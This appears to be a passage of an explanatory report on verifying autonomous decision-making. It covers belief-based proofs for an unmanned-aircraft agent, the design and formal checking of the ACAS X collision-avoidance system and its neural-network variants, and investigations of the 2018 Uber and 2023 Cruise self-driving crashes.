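The group ran its checks on a different emergency, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft and the normal right turn fails to evade it. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule, so the agent tries that first. If that also fails, it returns to base, which risks a collision with the intruder. An emergency landing carries the same risk and also endangers objects on the ground.

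The checker let each option succeed or fail and explored every resulting order of attempts. The group proved that whenever the chosen option violated a principle, every untried option violated one at least as serious. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check, over 54 states. But the planner was a stand-in, and the group wrote its options by hand, so the proof covers the choice among options but not the search for them.

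Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan only "to the best of its beliefs".

### Good decisions and false beliefs

In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues express the same qualification in logic. A traditional safety proof tries to establish

□ ¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens. Their method instead establishes

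□ B ¬bad

which means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They want to show that it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They do not show that its beliefs are true.

If the sensor breaks and never reports an object, the agent never believes that anything is approaching. The turn-right property applies only when the agent has that belief, so it remains true even if the aircraft collides with another. For its checks, the 2014 study assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the route planner and flight control software work properly.

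Fisher and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that nobody can model the real world exactly. They also argue that people judge one another the same way. We consider someone's behaviour safe if they competently made the safest decision they could with the information they had. Aircraft certification usually just assumes that the pilot means well, whereas engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail. Fisher and colleagues would assess the accuracy of the agent's beliefs separately.

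This resembles how regulators already treat pilots and equipment. In the 2011 study, Webster and colleagues note that making the right decisions is one of the skills a pilot needs for a licence, and that the sensors and other aircraft systems would need separate certification. If a pilot responds correctly to a false altimeter reading, the altimeter is at fault.

The comparison has a weakness, because good pilots also notice when an instrument is wrong, for instance by checking it against another. The agent in the 2014 study has a plan that unconditionally turns every message it receives into a belief. A programmer could add plans for comparing sensors, and the checker could test them. Without such plans, the program lacks part of a pilot's judgement, and a proof about its other decisions will not reveal the omission. The group did some early work on uncertainty in *Model Checking and the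 Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, where Webster, Fisher and colleagues added probabilities to their basic control program.

Engineers can still use the proof to support a claim about the real aircraft if they add evidence that the sensor reports every intruder in time and an analysis showing that the resulting turn avoids the intruder. The method makes these assumptions explicit, so a regulator can ask for the evidence behind each one.

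*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also gives the main decisions to a belief-desire-intention agent. Agent Java PathFinder checks the agent's program before it goes into operation, so the checking does not slow the agent down. The paper suggests translating the properties being checked into ordinary language so that people with no training in logic can judge whether those properties match what the system is supposed to do.

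Learned components can fit into this kind of design below the agent. A neural network that recognises aircraft in camera images could replace the sensor without affecting the proofs, as long as it sent the same kinds of message, because the checker has already tried every combination of those messages. The accuracy of the agent's beliefs would then depend on the network. A language model could also replace the planner in the brake-failure case, and the agent would still choose correctly among the options as labelled. But if the model's output left out the airport worker, the agent would turn right, because doing so would appear to risk only the aircraft itself.

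## An aircraft collision-avoidance system that computes its choices in advance

The Liverpool agent turned right to avoid an approaching aircraft because a programmer had written a plan for that situation. Airliners carry a separate system for such emergencies, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which also follows hand-written rules. For its intended successor, ACAS X, engineers instead describe how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer on the ground works out the best advice for millions of possible situations. The aircraft carries the answers in a table, and the system looks up the advice every second.

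### The rules in TCAS

The US Congress made TCAS compulsory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. The system first assumes that both aircraft will keep flying in straight lines. If they would pass too close, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then recommends the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots follow its instructions.

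Pilots do not always follow TCAS's advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, they did, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew was not following its advice and reversing its advice to the other crew. Engineers later changed the rules to cover that situation.

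TCAS also alerts too often. In some situations, more than 80 percent of its alerts occur during normal procedures that carry no risk of collision. Engineers have found this hard to correct because changing one rule or threshold can affect both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

### A model of motion and a set of costs

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. The version for airliners has these components:

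- A state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advice.
- The actions are the possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and giving no advice.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. They allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond early or late.
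- The costs are large for a near mid-air collision, and small for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include the previous advice, because a pilot already responding to "descend" will move differently from one who has heard nothing.

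Fox and Krause doubted that anyone could supply good probabilities for medical decisions. Engineers are better placed to supply them for collision avoidance, because aircraft obey well-understood physics and radar has recorded how pilots fly in a great many encounters. However, engineers have no comparable source for the penalties that the system assigns to different outcomes.

In an invented example, a collision has a penalty of 1, and its probability is 0.001 if the system waits and 0.0002 if it alerts the pilot.

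| Cost of an alert | Expected cost of alerting | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 + 0.0002 = 0.0007 | 0.001 | Alert |
| 0.001 | 0.001 + 0.0002 = 0.0012 | 0.001 | Wait |

This is the expected utility rule with costs in place of utilities. The aircraft and the danger are the same in both rows, but a collision is as bad as 2,000 alerts in the first and 1,000 in the second. The advice changes when an alert costs 0.0008, the amount by which alerting lowers the probability of a collision. The table that ACAS X carries is therefore optimal only for the costs its designers chose, and someone who objects to the advice may be objecting to those costs.

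The designers set the costs partly by trial and error. They ran simulations, showed the results to experts, adjusted the system and ran the simulations again, which took 15 months according to Katz, Moss and colleagues. The cost of an alert is thus partly a setting adjusted to make the system behave acceptably. Needless alerts do matter, because they distract pilots and lead them to distrust the system, but nobody measured that harm as a fraction of the harm of a collision.

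### Working backwards with the Bellman equation

The example assumed that the system must alert now or never. In fact it decides again every second, so the cost of waiting depends on what it would do next. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, takes this into account:

Q*(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q*(s′, a′)

- s is the present state, and a is the action under consideration.
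- Q*(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a now and the best available action at every later step.
- C(s, a) is the immediate cost, such as the cost of an alert.
- s′ is a possible next state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it.
- min Q*(s′, a′) is the lowest expected cost available from s′, over every action a′ that the system could take there.
- Σ means adding up the products for all possible next states.

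The best action in state s is the one with the lowest Q*(s, a). Some accounts use rewards instead, so the best action has the highest total, but it is the same action.

Suppose an alert costs 0.0005, so that alerting now has an expected cost of 0.0007, as in the first row of the table. There is a 95 percent chance that the other aircraft will have drifted clear by the next second. If it has not, the probability of a collision is 0.02 without an alert and 0.0075 with a late one. The late alert has an expected cost of 0.0005 + 0.0075 = 0.008, but the system will need it only 5 percent of the time. Waiting one second therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.008 = 0.0004, which is lower than the cost of alerting now (0.0007) or never alerting (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001).

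To fill in the table, the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when no decisions remain and every state is either a collision or not. It uses those outcomes to calculate Q* for every state one step earlier, then works back another step, and so on. This method, called dynamic programming, avoids following every possible path separately, which would be impractical because there are more paths than particles in the universe. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

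The table doesn't show the reasons for its advice, but engineers can plot sections of it. One plot surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed that ACAS X, unlike TCAS, may delay its alert when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, because one will probably drift above the other and make the right direction clearer.

Another plot, from a simplified model, shows no alert during the last five seconds before a collision. That model assumed every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert would be useless. Some pilots respond faster, and when the model accounts for them, the system can alert later in the encounter. The calculation was correct for both models, but a system using the first would have withheld a warning that might have saved lives.

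### Looking up the answer in flight

The table assumes that the system knows its exact state, but sensors are imprecise. In flight, ACAS X therefore represents its belief as a set of possible states with probabilities, and averages the stored costs over them. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 40 percent chance that it is slightly below. If descending costs 0.001 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, its average cost is

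0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0086

Climbing, with the two costs reversed, averages 0.0124. If waiting costs 0.006 either way, the system waits.

This average is quick to compute, but the stored costs are calculated as if the system will know its exact state from the next step onwards. The method therefore leaves out the benefit of actions that improve the system's information, such as the driverless car's gentle braking.

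Some requirements are difficult to build into the table, so the system adds further penalties during the lookup. One discourages advice to descend near the ground. Another helps two equipped aircraft coordinate. One aircraft chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other adds a large penalty to any advice that conflicts with it. If several aircraft are nearby, the system finds the worst expected result of each action against any of them and chooses the action for which that result is least bad.

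### Simulated encounters against TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a prototype to TCAS on more than 100,000 encounters from radar records and on others they generated from statistical models of air traffic.

| Measure | Change with ACAS X |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | 47 percent lower |
| Alerts overall | 40 percent fewer |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically, as intended | 56 percent fewer |
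| Alerts when aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart vertically, as intended | 78 percent fewer |
| Alerts on approaches to parallel runways | 38 percent more |

About 9 percent of the near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system remained with TCAS, and 4.8 percent remained with ACAS X. The article also reports a 54 percent improvement in safety, but that figure seems to be the second percentage divided by the first, not the reduction from TCAS to ACAS X.

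ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches, which bring aircraft close together on purpose, because the designers had not included them in the model. A variant called ACAS Xo now handles such procedures.

The comparison probably makes ACAS X look somewhat better than it is, because its developers ran the tests themselves and, over six rounds, had tuned the system on the same kinds of encounter they used to judge it. Flight tests provide separate evidence about alerts. Developers flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version, ACAS Xa, and airline pilots later used it for nine months, which revealed further adjustments to make. But jet airliners collide about once in 650 million flight hours, so no flight test could measure the collision risk directly.

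European researchers therefore also used simulation. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares ACAS Xa with TCAS on encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, regards ACAS Xa as equivalent to the latest version of TCAS in European airspace, a more modest judgement than the developers' figure of 47 percent.

### Advice that was not safe

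A simulation tests only the encounters that someone chose or a program randomly generated. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead proved mathematically where each piece of advice is safe, then compared the results with the table in a prototype of ACAS X.

For each advisory, the proof covers every path a pilot could fly while obeying it. It uses a flat cylinder around the aircraft, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below, and includes everywhere that cylinder could pass through. If the other aircraft starts outside that region, a near mid-air collision is impossible. A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, confirmed the result.

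Unlike the Liverpool group's proofs, which concerned what an agent believed, these proofs concern where the aircraft actually are. But they depend on strong assumptions, namely that the two aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity relative to each other, that the other aircraft holds its vertical speed, and that the pilot obeys the system within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

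Jeannin and colleagues checked the table's advice at all 648 billion stored combinations of values, which took a computer cluster about eight days. They counted a counterexample wherever the advice failed their test and other available advice would have passed. When they required the first advice to be safe even if the system never changed it, they found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion combinations in which the pilot had not yet received advice.

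Simple arithmetic is enough to follow one of these. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. Another aircraft, 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, is descending at 25 feet per second. The two are closing horizontally at 200 feet per second, so they will pass each other in 20 seconds. If nobody intervenes, the first aircraft will have climbed 660 feet and the second will have descended to 100 feet above the first one's starting altitude, so they will pass 560 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the first aircraft gains only about 68 feet, and the advice causes a near mid-air collision, with the two aircraft passing about 32 feet apart vertically.

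The full system could still have changed its advice during those 20 seconds. To avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the danger persists. When Jeannin and colleagues tried many of the counterexamples on the full system, later advice resolved many of them. They therefore devised a weaker test, which checks only whether some later advisory could still correct the first.

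Between 32 million and 899 million states failed this test, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one of them, the other aircraft is 300 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 2,000. The table's advice is to keep descending. But the fastest descent the system can request is 2,500 feet per minute, so the pilot can't stay below the other aircraft. Advice to climb would have worked at the start, but after a few seconds it is too late to climb.

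At most 0.14 percent of the stored states failed the weaker test, but this is not the chance of meeting one in flight, because some states are much rarer than others. Not every counterexample is dangerous, since the test is sometimes stricter than necessary and a real aircraft descending steeply may well level off. However, the researchers gave the system the exact positions of both aircraft, and they did not check the values it calculates between stored points. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advice passed the weaker test.

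The developers had already found the "do not climb" problem in simulation and were correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues gave them a set of test encounters built from the more serious counterexamples. These results cover only one development version, so they do not show how many such states remain in the system that regulators later approved.

### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. Its table for turns alone takes up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into the certified computers aircraft carry. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to reproduce the table's scores. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs, such as distance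 and speed, and scores five choices: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

An engineer can check every entry of a table but not every input to a network, which accepts any number within a range, including values between the points used in training. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered even 1.5 million simulated encounters too few to show that such a network never gives faulty advice. They wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If the program establishes that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

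Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once every unit is set to either pass its number on or output zero, the problem reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex method can solve. But 300 units with two settings each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex starts by allowing values that violate the ReLU rule, then corrects them one unit at a time. It tries both settings of a unit only after several corrections have failed. Often, it needed to do this for only about a tenth of the units.

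| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" has a cost below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41; the program ran out of time on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in two situations with an aircraft directly ahead | 42 for each | Proved for all |
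| The network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Ran out of time |
| After a weak left turn, with large vertical separation, the network advises the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

Reluplex also proved three other properties, each for a single network.

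The refutations had different consequences. The researchers decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, so the property was at fault. The network in the last row disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the developers planned to retrain it. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proofs about that network would have to be run again.

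The program also tested whether small input errors could change the advice. In two of five test situations, no change of up to 0.025 in any input altered the advice, but a change within 0.05 did. A sensor error of that size could therefore change the advice in those situations.

Even Reluplex's successful proofs could be wrong, because it used rounded arithmetic for speed and its safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee a correct result. More importantly, a network can satisfy every property in the table and still guide two aircraft into a collision a few seconds later. Katz, Barrett and colleagues suggest combining their method with safe regions like those Jeannin's group calculated, so that a proof about the network's advice would also cover what happens when the aircraft follows it.

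Work on both problems continued in 2026. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes an attempt to shrink the tables without neural networks, by storing them as branching yes-or-no decisions.

### Versions and deployment in 2026

Every version of ACAS X produces advice, and what differs is who or what carries it out.

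| Version | Aircraft | Advice | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | Climb or descend | Pilot on board |
| ACAS Xo | The same aircraft during special procedures, such as parallel approaches | Climb or descend | Pilot on board |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Climb, descend or turn | Pilot on board, if there is one |
| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | Climb, descend or turn | Remote pilot or autopilot |
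| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Climb, descend or turn | Remote pilot or autopilot |

ACAS Xa has come furthest toward adoption. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, the US organisation that develops standards for aviation equipment, accepted it as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration has since issued instructions for manufacturers. FlightGlobal reported that from 10 March 2025, airliners in the EU could carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS. Katz, Moss and colleagues expect TCAS to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives.

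In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., even though TCAS had worked as its designers intended. The collision increased the pressure for change. In April 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026*. According to a House Armed Services Committee summary, *ALERT Act Section by Section*, the bill would require ACAS Xa on some aircraft, set deadlines for fitting it to existing ones, and make the Federal Aviation Administration work towards a finished standard for ACAS Xr. The bill also deals with the altitude below which ACAS Xa withholds advice.

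Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of the Washington accident in which ACAS Xr was the only system that consistently avoided the collision. One reconstructed accident is weak evidence of general performance, but NASA had already flown ACAS Xr on a crewed helicopter in October 2023. Rorie and Smith (2024) describe those tests in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*. In March 2026 the European standards organisation EUROCAE was still inviting comments on a draft standard for ACAS Xr.

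EUROCAE published *ED-275*, a European standard for ACAS Xu, in 2020. Unmanned Airspace reports that US equipment standards in force since February 2026 include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. An operator can connect the system to a remote pilot's display or directly to the autopilot.

With the autopilot responding, the model no longer has to allow for a pilot's delay or for a crew following a controller's conflicting instruction, as happened over Überlingen. But a pilot on board can sometimes look out and see that the other aircraft is not where the sensors place it. The autopilot turns or climbs based on the sensor data alone, and a remote pilot may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake.

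## Two self-driving car crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

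Both cars recorded what their software detected and decided, so investigators could reconstruct each crash to a fraction of a second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reported on Tempe in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). For San Francisco, the main sources need more caution, because they are reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for the study of internet law, says that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light, which makes their admissions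 of fault more credible than their excuses.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. To predict where an object would go, its software first classified the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then combined a goal typical of that class with the object's earlier positions. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

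Two features of this design proved dangerous. The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. If it had kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross.

The woman crossed from left to right, at night, where there was no crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane.

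| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
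| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions. That left it with only one position, and it needed at least two to work out which way she was moving. It never predicted that she would cross the road.

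At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned turn.

### One second without braking

At this point the software's assessment was roughly correct. It classified her as a bicycle, but it placed her in front of the car and predicted a collision. The failure that followed was in decision-making. The software began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back emergency braking.

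Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because of false alarms, which make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The extra second let the software check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the driver time to take over.

The one-second delay applied when avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a deceleration that increased at more than 5 metres per second cubed. After the delay, the software would brake up to those limits if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe.

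The design therefore relied on the driver in the worst emergencies but did not warn her when the suppression began. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows what the delay cost. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of

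19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared

Police tests showed that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, so instant full braking might just have saved the pedestrian. Under the software's own limits, deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the suppression without also loosening those limits would therefore have helped only a little.

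ACAS X also delays some alerts, but only when waiting has a lower expected cost than alerting immediately. Uber's delay was the same length no matter how little time remained.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. They have some support from track tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, in which an ordinary XC90 either avoided a dummy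 pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### Why the safety driver was not watching

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

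Uber banned phones and required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, but it rarely reviewed the camera recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. In autumn 2017 it also stopped putting two people in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining person had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

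The NTSB reviewed research on monitoring automated systems and found that people are consistently very poor at it. The evidence comes from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a human supervisor becomes less reliable as the system improves. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control, so she had a lot of practice watching a car that usually worked properly.

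The studies all predate 2020, and most concern tasks other than driving. They also cannot distinguish drifting attention from a decision to watch television. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the woman's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

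Green disputes that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that repeating the route so many times made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" wrongly blames the driver's mind. His argument explains a wandering mind better than it explains using a phone. But his criticism of the design is hard to rebut, because Uber's software relied on a continuously attentive driver as its fallback, and Uber's disciplinary records showed that drivers were not always attentive.

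### The crash in San Francisco

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
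|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
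| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

Cruise's software, unlike Uber's, classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planning software checked those paths only against the Cruise car's own route. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her, or for where that might send her.

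After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car tracked her only intermittently. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible person. This was a better rule than Uber's for unidentified objects, but it took effect only a quarter of a second before impact.

### How pulling over became harmful

After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Pulling over is often sensible because it clears the lane and takes the car away from active traffic. Cruise also had a reason to favour it, since its stranded cars had been heavily criticised for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. Engineers call the state that such a manoeuvre aims for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard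 definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

The choice depended on where the car had been hit. To work that out, the software used tracking data from just before the impact. By then the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software inferred that she had hit the side of the car, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact.

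The software made a second error, about whether the car could stop where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule, but its map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place. If the software had been right about either her position or the lane edge, the car would probably have stayed put. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped, because Exponent found that the software treated everything it hit, other than vehicles, as a vulnerable road user.

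Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, causing a mismatch between its wheel speeds, and the car finally stopped because the software handled this as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Pulling over was the correct action given what the software believed, so a proof like the Liverpool group's for its aircraft, which shows that an agent chooses well according to its beliefs, would not have revealed a fault. The flaw was that the software acted on its best guess as though it were certain. If dragging a person is 1,000 times worse than blocking the road, the ratio used earlier for a collision and a delay, moving is better only when the chance that somebody is under the car is below one in a thousand. That much confidence is not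 justified when a car has just hit something it treats as a possible person and has since lost track of it.

Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends that it wait briefly for remote assistance staff to connect. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. When emergency crews arrived, they asked the staff to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

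*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible even though the safety driver in Tempe did not prevent that crash, because a distracted driver who misses a pedestrian in the distance would probably still notice running over one. Exponent cites research that most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds, and the car moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact.

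### Would a human driver have done better?

In Tempe, an attentive driver probably would have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site, and the NTSB calculates that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This estimate looks cautious because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the whole 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, and allowing for that gives the driver about 2.6 seconds to brake.

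According to Exponent's report on the Cruise crash, drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to unexpected hazards at night. With those reaction times, many attentive drivers would have avoided the woman in the Uber crash, and the slowest would have hit her at less than 30 mph. Visibility was probably good enough for them to see her in time. A police officer approaching the site saw a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet, though he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

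In San Francisco the answer depends on the moment. Exponent calculated that the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian completely. Subtracting that from the time of each earlier event gives the time available to react:

| Event | Time to react (seconds) | Typical human reaction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her | 2.1 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| She separates from the Nissan | 0.4 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
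| She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 0 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

Exponent concludes that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her at any of these points. The figures mostly support this, although the quickest drivers might have avoided her by responding to the Nissan's collision. Exponent also suggests that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to that collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because a computer with 2.1 seconds to spare should have been able to stop. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard, comparing the car sometimes with a highly capable robot and sometimes with an ordinary person.

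A careful human might have done better earlier, while the pedestrian was still walking. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stood in the next lane for almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, and a cautious driver could have slowed down on seeing her there. But the Nissan's driver, who was also human, hit her without braking and then fled.

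The comparison with an alert driver is clearest after the impact. Exponent accepts that such a driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. This admission is strong evidence because Exponent was Cruise's own consultant, and it concerns the part of the crash that Cruise's software alone caused.

### Software changes, the recall and legal outcomes

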